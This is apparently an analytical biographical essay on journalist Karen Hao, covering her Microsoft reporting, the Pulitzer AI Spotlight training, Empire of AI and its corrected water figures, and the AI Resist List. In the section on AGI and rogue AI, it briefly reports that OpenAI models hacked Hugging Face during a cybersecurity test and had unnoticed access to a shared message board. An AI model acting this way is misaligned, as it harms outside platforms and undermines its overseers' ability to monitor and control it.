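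The story documents Microsoft's secrecy better than its water use. Four former employees told Hao that Microsoft had sidelined staff proposals for new tools to help customers measure the carbon footprint of their cloud use. Two of them said the proposals included publishing the energy and water efficiency of every Microsoft data centre, and that executives worried some sites would look worse than Google's. Microsoft later published regional averages, explaining that customers could choose only between regions. Noelle Walsh, who ran the data-centre division, confirmed that her team had estimated how AI would increase its use of resources, but she would not tell Hao the estimates.

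Hao reported that Microsoft's use of water and electricity grew by about a third in fiscal year 2022, during the "initial uptick" in its AI business. That year ended in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, so the figure can't measure the boom that the rest of the article describes.

Later in 2024 she reported that Microsoft was selling AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to fight climate change. She obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents, interviewed 15 current and former employees and executives, and found that Microsoft had marketed its technology to companies such as ExxonMobil and Chevron as a tool for finding and developing new oil and gas reserves. Marketplace's *How Big Tech is courting Big Oil* (2024), an interview with Hao, contrasted this with Microsoft's promise to be carbon-negative by 2030.

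Microsoft could keep that promise and still sell to Exxon, because it pledged only to remove more carbon than it emits itself. The sales do much more to undermine its broader claim that AI will help the climate, because assessing that claim means counting the extra oil as well as the better batteries.

Marketplace called Hao a freelance reporter in that October interview, which is compatible with being a contributing writer at *The Atlantic*, since magazines often give that title to regular freelancers. Her biographies disagree about when she stopped holding the title. She still had it in May 2024, but a biography from the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, says she was "formerly" a contributing writer, on a page last updated no earlier than August 2025.

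### The AI Spotlight Series

The Pulitzer Center had helped pay for the AI colonialism series, and Hao went back to the Center with an idea for teaching other journalists about AI. She expected AI to affect nearly every desk in a newsroom, and she wanted reporters to have free training. The Center announced the resulting AI Spotlight Series, with Hao as its lead designer, on 10 April 2024 (Pulitzer Center, 2024).

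Her four co-designers were Lam Thuy Vo, an investigative reporter at The Markup; Gabriel Geiger, an investigative reporter at Lighthouse Reports; Tom Simonite, a senior editor at *WIRED*; and Gideon Lichfield, who had edited both *WIRED* and *MIT Technology Review*. The MacArthur Foundation and the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab provided the first funding, and the Ford Foundation joined them. Nieman Lab's *Pulitzer’s AI Spotlight Series will train 1,000 journalists on AI accountability reporting* (2024) reported that the designers had agreed to take a pay cut if necessary to keep the courses free.

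About 40 journalists came to the first session on 21 April at the University of California, Berkeley, where Hao had once sat in on classes to learn what journalists did. She thought reporters who understood the basics of AI would start to see stories on their own beats, and she said she watched this happen during the session.

The introductory course lasts 90 minutes and is open to anyone who registers. It is for reporters who know little or nothing about AI, such as a health reporter whose local hospital has bought a new system. They learn some history, how the technology works and what terms like "neural network" mean, then look at what makes a good accountability story.

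The "Reporting on AI Intensive" is for journalists who already cover technology. They have to apply, and Nieman Lab gave the limit as 25 to 30 people. They meet for six hours over three days, with about an hour of homework between sessions:

- On the first day they study how engineers train a deep-learning model, the supply chain behind it, and enough data analysis to investigate bias.
- The second day is about reporting on governments and communities, including how to document harm and spend time with the people affected.
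- On the third day they turn to generative AI and to companies, including how to find sources inside them. A workshop on story pitches follows.

Editors get a separate course because they decide what runs. Marina Walker Guevara, the Pulitzer Center's executive editor, said reporters who pitched AI stories to general newspapers often heard that the paper didn't cover technology, even when the story was about its own city. Hao didn't want to train reporters who would have to spend their time persuading their editors. The course teaches editors to question pitches, choose headlines and artwork that don't mislead, and treat AI as a story about work, schools or policing as well as technology.

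The programme prioritised journalists from the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia. Hao told Nieman Lab that most AI coverage came from rich countries and was about them. She argued that the way to find out whether AI benefits everyone is to report on the communities with the least say in it. The focus also made practical sense, since much of the industry's labour is in places like Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines, where local reporters can reach workers more easily than visitors can. The organisers held online sessions in several time zones and scheduled workshops in Manila and Bogotá.

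The courses teach Hao's kind of journalism. Their guiding questions include where AI is working, but also "Who is being harmed, and who stands to profit?" Their stated aim is to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism", though the listed skills include finding dangers and failures but not benefits. That omission is defensible in a course on accountability, especially as companies already pay people to publicise the benefits, but such a course would be a poor choice as a reporter's only introduction to AI.

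### Counting the journalists and the effect

The programme originally aimed to train 1,000 journalists by March 2026. Pulitzer Center's *Reflections on the Inaugural AI Spotlight Series* (2025) called this a first-year goal and said the programme had passed it within six months. By January 2025 it had trained more than 1,600 people. Pulitzer Center (2025) put the total at nearly 3,000, in seven languages, when it released the curriculum as 14 free modules that November. Anyone may adapt and share the modules for non-commercial purposes, with credit and under the same licence terms.

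These totals count a 90-minute webinar the same as the three-day course. Only 12 online events had taken place by January 2025, and the two advanced courses were small by design, so most of the 1,600 must have attended the introduction.

The number of countries is less certain. The January 2025 review counted participants from 122, but a later Pulitzer Center page gives only 80, for a total of more than 3,000 participants that now includes members of civil society groups. A cumulative count can't fall, and the review gave 80 as the figure for the intensive alone, so someone may have copied it into the later total by mistake. Even for the intensive, 80 is surprisingly high, because it would require almost three full classes with no two people from the same country. The figure of 122 is more believable, as the introductory webinars alone had drawn people from 112 countries.

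There is less evidence that the training worked. The Pulitzer Center surveyed people after the introductory webinar. Of the 278 who answered, 96 per cent found it beneficial and 88 per cent agreed that it had improved their ability to report on AI. Of the editors who responded about their own course, 92 per cent said they would recommend it.

The survey was anonymous, which makes polite answers less likely. But the respondents had chosen to attend and to reply, and people who left early or lost interest were less likely to reply. The answers show that the course satisfied a good number of the people it was meant for, and they helped the coaches improve it, for example by adding more interactive exercises. They can't show how the typical participant felt or whether anyone's reporting got better, since people are poor judges of their own skills 90 minutes after learning them.

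The best evidence that the training affected published work is one story by Indulekha Aravind, an experienced features writer in India who had never covered AI. After attending the introduction, she investigated how much water data centres use in Indian cities that are short of it. She wrote that she "definitely would not have taken up this issue" without the session. Her account is more informative than a satisfaction score because it describes what she did and what she would have done otherwise. But the Pulitzer Center picked this example to illustrate its success, and Hao had covered the same subject in Arizona shortly before.

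The intensive has more structure than the webinar, so the Pulitzer Center could test it better by comparing what participants published over the following year with the work of similar applicants who didn't get a place.

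## Empire of AI and the work that followed, 2025 to 2026

Penguin Press published *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI* on 20 May 2025. It became a bestseller and won six awards. That December, Hao corrected the book's most striking figure on water, which was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Since then she has helped build a project that encourages people to resist the AI industry and joined the board of a research institute that opposes the industry's current direction.

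### How Hao made the book

Hao had her argument before she chose OpenAI as her main subject. According to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, she began thinking about a book in mid-2022, after the AI colonialism series, and ChatGPT's arrival convinced her to write it. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she hadn't expected to write so much about OpenAI. She wanted to show the AI industry turning into a new form of empire and needed one company's story to lead readers through it.

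Empire of AI reports that Hao conducted "over 300 interviews with around 260 people". Other accounts of her research give figures between 250 and 300, partly because some count people and others count interviews. She interviewed more than 90 people from OpenAI and about 40 from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling company Scale AI. She also drew on letters, company memos and Slack messages.

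OpenAI did not cooperate. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that the company's communications team invited Hao to interview employees at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation. Altman would not speak to her either, and criticised the book on social media.

Her portrait of him therefore comes from other people, many of whom had worked with him or fallen out with him. She told Hendrix that people who shared his aims at the time loved him and thought him the best ally they could have, while those who didn't hated him and saw him as a threat. This is a sensible way to reconcile their conflicting accounts, and some of his former colleagues have since described him in similar terms under oath.

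Hao did the rest of the reporting from about half a dozen countries. In Colombia she profiled a refugee who labelled data for pennies on gig-work platforms. In Chile and Uruguay she met activists fighting proposed data centres. In Kenya she interviewed Mophat Okinyi, who had labelled harmful text for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing firm.

Okinyi worked on the sexual-content team and at one point had a quota of 15,000 items a month. Some of the text came from the internet, and some from AI models that OpenAI had prompted to write more examples. The workers had to read each sexual passage closely enough to decide whether it was abusive and whether the abuse involved children. Hao told Hendrix that the work broke Okinyi and that his marriage ended.

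### The empire argument

Hao calls the leading AI companies empires because she thinks they gather resources and power as colonial empires did. Empires claimed land and minerals that belonged to others, she argues, and AI companies train their models on people's data and the work of writers and artists, usually without asking. The companies also depend on cheap labour, such as Okinyi's.

She also cites the companies' control over research. They employ and fund so many AI researchers that they can influence what the public learns about the technology's faults. Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell is an example.

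The last part of Hao's comparison between AI companies and empires is that both claim a civilising mission. She told Hendrix that the British Empire justified itself by claiming to be better than the Dutch, and the French by claiming to be better than the British, and that each believed it was helping the people it ruled get to heaven. In her account, AI companies promise AGI for the benefit of all humanity, and each warns of disaster if a less scrupulous rival builds it first. DeepMind was pursuing AGI before OpenAI existed, but she says OpenAI made it a race by presenting itself as the good alternative to Google and then building ever larger models to stay ahead.

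This is the most useful part of the argument because it explains how companies whose founders distrusted one another's motives ended up doing much the same thing. Hao's argument about labour is weaker on motives than on conditions. She said there was no clear reason, only an ideological one, for paying researchers millions and Okinyi about $2 an hour. But there is an economic reason, since few people can do the research and a great many need work. That imbalance doesn't make the wage fair or excuse the harm, but it can produce the same wage even if nobody believes Kenyans are inferior.

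Hao had applied the empire comparison to the whole industry in her 2022 series, but in the book she treats each company as its own empire. She told Hendrix that Silicon Valley and the United States government were now using each other to expand. As a precedent, she cited the British East India Company, which began as a trader, used its economic power to gain political power, and ruled much of India before the British state took over.

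"Empire" describes what AI companies want better than it describes the power they have so far. Unlike the East India Company, which had an army, they still need permits. Some of the communities in Hao's reporting delayed or changed projects by opposing them.

Hao doesn't reject AI altogether. She writes that better health care, education and clean energy often need "significantly smaller AI models and a diversity of other approaches". Her claim is plausible for specific tasks such as reading medical scans, or for the Māori language tools she had reported on in New Zealand. It is less convincing for general-purpose systems, which have become much more capable largely because companies made them bigger.

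### AGI and the fear of rogue AI

Hao thinks fear of rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, distracts people from the power a few companies already have. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026), a July repeat of a May 2025 interview, she says that AGI is not "scientifically grounded" and that "quasi-religious movements" have grown up around it in Silicon Valley. Her book has some support for the second claim, since it describes Sutskever burning a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence at two company retreats.

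Strange rituals don't show that the fear behind them is mistaken, however. AGI is vaguely defined, but a system could escape control or take over most office work without being conscious and without anyone agreeing that it counted as AGI. The *New Yorker* critic Benjamin Wallace-Wells, in a review quoted on Hao's page for *Empire of AI*, found her persuasive that people should worry less about AI's supposed "sentience" and more about labour and the environment. That is good advice about sentience, but people who fear losing control of AI worry mainly about what it can do.

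In July 2026, several OpenAI researchers signed a petition on preparing to slow AI development. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

They also had a recent example that makes it hard to call loss of control merely hypothetical. OpenAI had been training models for months while the models had access to a shared message board. Zvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company discovered this only after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

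Hao's account of power helps explain such failures, since companies in a race have less time for supervision. She told Cadwalladr that replacing a bad chief executive with a good one would not solve the problem, because billions of people would still have no formal way to hold that person to account. People worried about loss of control can accept all of this and still disagree with her about whether accountability would be enough, since a company that answers to the public could still build something it can't control.

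Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Hao appears not to have commented publicly on these endorsements. In her latest substantial interview, published two weeks earlier as *How the imperial myth of AI's inevitability fuels resource extraction*, she told Mahale that "decolonial" AI systems had to be local. This suggests that a slowdown endorsed by four large companies would not satisfy her.

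Later events give her some support. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. This fits well with Hao's usual advice to look at a company's incentives before its statements. The faster pace doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

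### Reviews and awards

Most reviewers admired the book. In *The Nation*, Deck called it "a meticulous history of the company" and found the empire argument compelling, especially where Hao based it on particular people and places. But he thought the argument often fades when she returns to boardroom intrigue in San Francisco. This may be because the OpenAI story, which she planned as a way to lead readers to the larger argument, is also the more gripping of the two.

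Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, came out at about the same time and drew on many of the same sources. Tim Wu, a law professor and former White House official, reviewed the two together for *The New York Times*. He found Hao's book broader, darker and more critical, and called it "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley". Hagey's book better suits readers who mainly want to understand Altman, and Hao's those who want to know how OpenAI's growth has affected people elsewhere.

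*Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction in March 2026, three months after Hao had corrected an error in the book. It also won the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism. Hao also lists the LA Times Book Award, the Whiting Award and the Porchlight Business Book Award. *Time* named her to its 2025 list of influential people in AI.

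### The water error

The error was in the chapter "Plundered Earth", in a passage about a data centre Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago with about 88,000 residents. Hao wrote that the data centre could use "more than one thousand times the amount of water" that the district's population consumed in a year. She repeated the claim to Hendrix when the book came out.

In November 2025 Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, challenged the book's figure for water use in Cerrillos. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) divided the figure by the local population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day. People need to drink about ten times that to stay alive, and the average Chilean buys about 180 litres of mains water a day. He guessed that someone had mistaken cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each, for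 litres.

Hao replied in the comments below the post. She wrote that most of his criticisms came from "philosophical differences", but she took the number seriously. It came from the local water agency's answer to a freedom of information request, and it had seemed strange to her as well. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it had confused the units but got no answer. They then checked with Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the story, who corroborated the number.

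Hao and Masley then discussed the agency's document. In the translation she posted, the word "liters" appears only in the question, which the agency had copied into its reply. Masley also pointed out that a separate report gave 54 million cubic metres for the agency's whole area, of which Cerrillos used about a tenth. That tenth was almost exactly Hao's number, but in cubic metres rather than liters.

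The collaborator investigated again and confirmed the mistake. On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction with the new calculation, in which only the residents' use changed:

| | First edition | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre's possible use, per year | 5,329,584,000 litres | 5,329,584,000 litres |
| Cerrillos residents' use in 2019 | 5,097,946 litres | 5,097,946,720 litres |
| Data centre compared with residents | 1,045 times | 1.045 times |

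The book now says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Hao thanked Masley, took full responsibility, and accepted that she would have avoided the error by checking whether the numbers made sense. Masley praised her for being "super direct".

The mistake is more troubling because Hao had suspected it. The people who corroborated the figure may have just seen it before, and a minute's division would have been a better test than asking them. The impossible number, which suited her argument, was published even though she had an engineering degree and four fact-checkers.

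They still disagree about how much water the data centre would have used. Google's figure of 169 litres a second was the most it would have had permission to draw. Masley compared the Cerrillos data centre with a Google site in Oregon that had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. On that basis, the Cerrillos data centre would have used about 22 per cent as much water as the residents, or 3 per cent of the wider system's supply.

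Hao declined to apply a discount because the data centre was only a proposal and scientists don't agree on what the discount should be. She added that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48 per cent increase for three existing data centres. The Spanish example is a good answer to Masley's claim that no data centre regularly uses its full allowance, because Amazon would hardly have asked for more if it expected to use a fifth of what it had. But one site in Oregon is still some evidence for a discount, and readers can't tell from "could use" that the number is a maximum. Hao could have called it one and said that actual use might be much lower.

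Her other correction concerned AI's worldwide water use. She had written that AI could "consume" between 1.1 and 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. Their figure was for withdrawal, all the water taken from a source, including water that power stations use for cooling and then return. Their forecast for consumption, the water that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates, was only about a tenth as large. Masley calculated that about 3 per cent of Hao's figure was drinking water used in data centres.

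In the new wording, AI could "use" this much "predominantly fresh water", including the water needed to generate electricity. This is accurate but still easy to misread, because it omits that most of the water returns to its source. De Vries-Gao's *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2025), one of the studies Hao recommended in her correction, gives a better sense of scale. It put AI's water footprint for 2025 at between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres, close to the Riverside forecast for consumption and far below the 4.2 to 6.6 trillion litres in Hao's book.

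### What survives of her case on water

The corrections seriously weaken any claim that data centres use more water than whole cities, or that AI is a leading cause of water shortages. Masley notes that in Maricopa County, Arizona, data centres account for about 0.12 per cent of water use and golf courses for 3.8 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water*, whose author greatly respects Hao as a critic of the industry, concludes that wasting water is not among the AI industry's faults.

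Her claims about where companies build don't depend on the wrong number. In Democracy Now!'s *Empire of AI*, she cited a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of new data centres were going into places short of water, and argued that location matters as well as the global total. She is right, though the effect on a town also depends on how much water a site uses and what else draws on the supply.

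Her evidence of secrecy also stands. Uruguay's environment ministry refused to reveal how much water a planned Google data centre would need, so the researcher Daniel Pena sued and won. In March 2023 the ministry disclosed that the centre would need two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people use. Masley thinks it would actually have used about 0.3 per cent of the local system's supply. Even the full two million gallons would have been only about 1.5 per cent, but residents couldn't weigh that against the benefits until the court forced the ministry to publish the figure. Google later switched to a cooling system that uses no water and cut the project to a third of its size.

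More broadly, Masley objects that Hao describes colonial torture and plunder and then presents data centres as more of the same, when a country might simply be trading some water for taxable industry. It is fair to call this a trade only if people know the terms and can refuse them. People in Uruguay didn't know the terms, which supports Hao. But the project then changed a great deal, which suggests the country had more power than a colony would.

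### Films, a podcast and the AI Resist List

Hao now freelances, gives talks and works on joint projects. She says she has produced short documentaries for More Perfect Union, a nonprofit outlet that covers working people, and co-hosted *The Interface*, a BBC podcast. She has also written opinion articles for *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. She sits on the board of AI Now, an institute whose research challenges the current direction of AI development.

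Her most openly political project is the AI Resist List, a public database of opposition to the AI industry, which launched on 20 May 2026. Hao built it with other journalists, scholars and researchers. *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, by one of these collaborators, Molnar (2026), lists the supporting organisations as the Distributed AI Research Institute, the British group We and AI, and the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Canada. Two journalists from Syria and the US-Mexico border region did the initial research. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a particular region are from outside rich countries.

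The list covers much more than protest. In Japan, a union went to a labour commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages, and won concessions in a settlement. In Nairobi, data workers founded an association that now has nearly 900 members. Residents of Quilicura, near Santiago, spent 12 hours posing as a chatbot and answered 25,000 prompts from 68 countries, to make people think about what they give up when they ask a machine.

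Hao's theory of how such efforts could succeed resembles "pillars of support" in the study of nonviolent resistance, the idea that rulers depend on many institutions and weaken when those institutions stop cooperating. She told Cadwalladr that AI companies need other people's land, labour and money, and become unstable when people withhold even a little. She also said protests had stalled more than $100 billion of data-centre projects in the United States in 2025.

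The protests are strong evidence that local opposition can slow construction. Her other example, OpenAI's closure of its video generator, Sora, is much less convincing. She attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power, nervous investors and flat usage, and called all of it "grassroots action", but people who lose interest in an app are not usually protesting. She also said the empire was "beginning to crumble", although she told C-VILLE Weekly that the companies had "only grown more powerful" since her book came out.

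### Journalism or advocacy

In *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, Hao told Leong that an important function of journalism is "to hold power to account". She had rejected neutrality years earlier. She sees informing people as a way to return power to them, a purpose that both the book and the list serve.

But the list is advocacy, even though its makers used a reporter's methods to check its facts. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*, Hao said the list showed how anyone can take part in "applying pressure to the AI industry". Its makers also included groups only with their consent, except for one person they couldn't reach. That is a reasonable way to protect vulnerable people, but an investigative reporter would not let Facebook decide whether to appear in a story.

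It is harder to judge whether advocacy affects her reporting. A commenter under Masley's post called her "ludicrously credulous" about claims that make AI look bad. The Cerrillos figure is good evidence for that charge, because she doubted it and printed it anyway. The evidence against it is that she explained how the number got into the book, sent a critic the document that proved him right, and corrected the text within about a month.

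*Empire of AI* is still journalism, because its argument rests on interviews and documents and because Hao changed the text when a critic proved it wrong. Her newer roles create a more ordinary conflict of interest. She lists them in her biography, so readers can allow for them, but an editor would have good reason not to assign her a news story about AI Now or a campaign on the Resist List.
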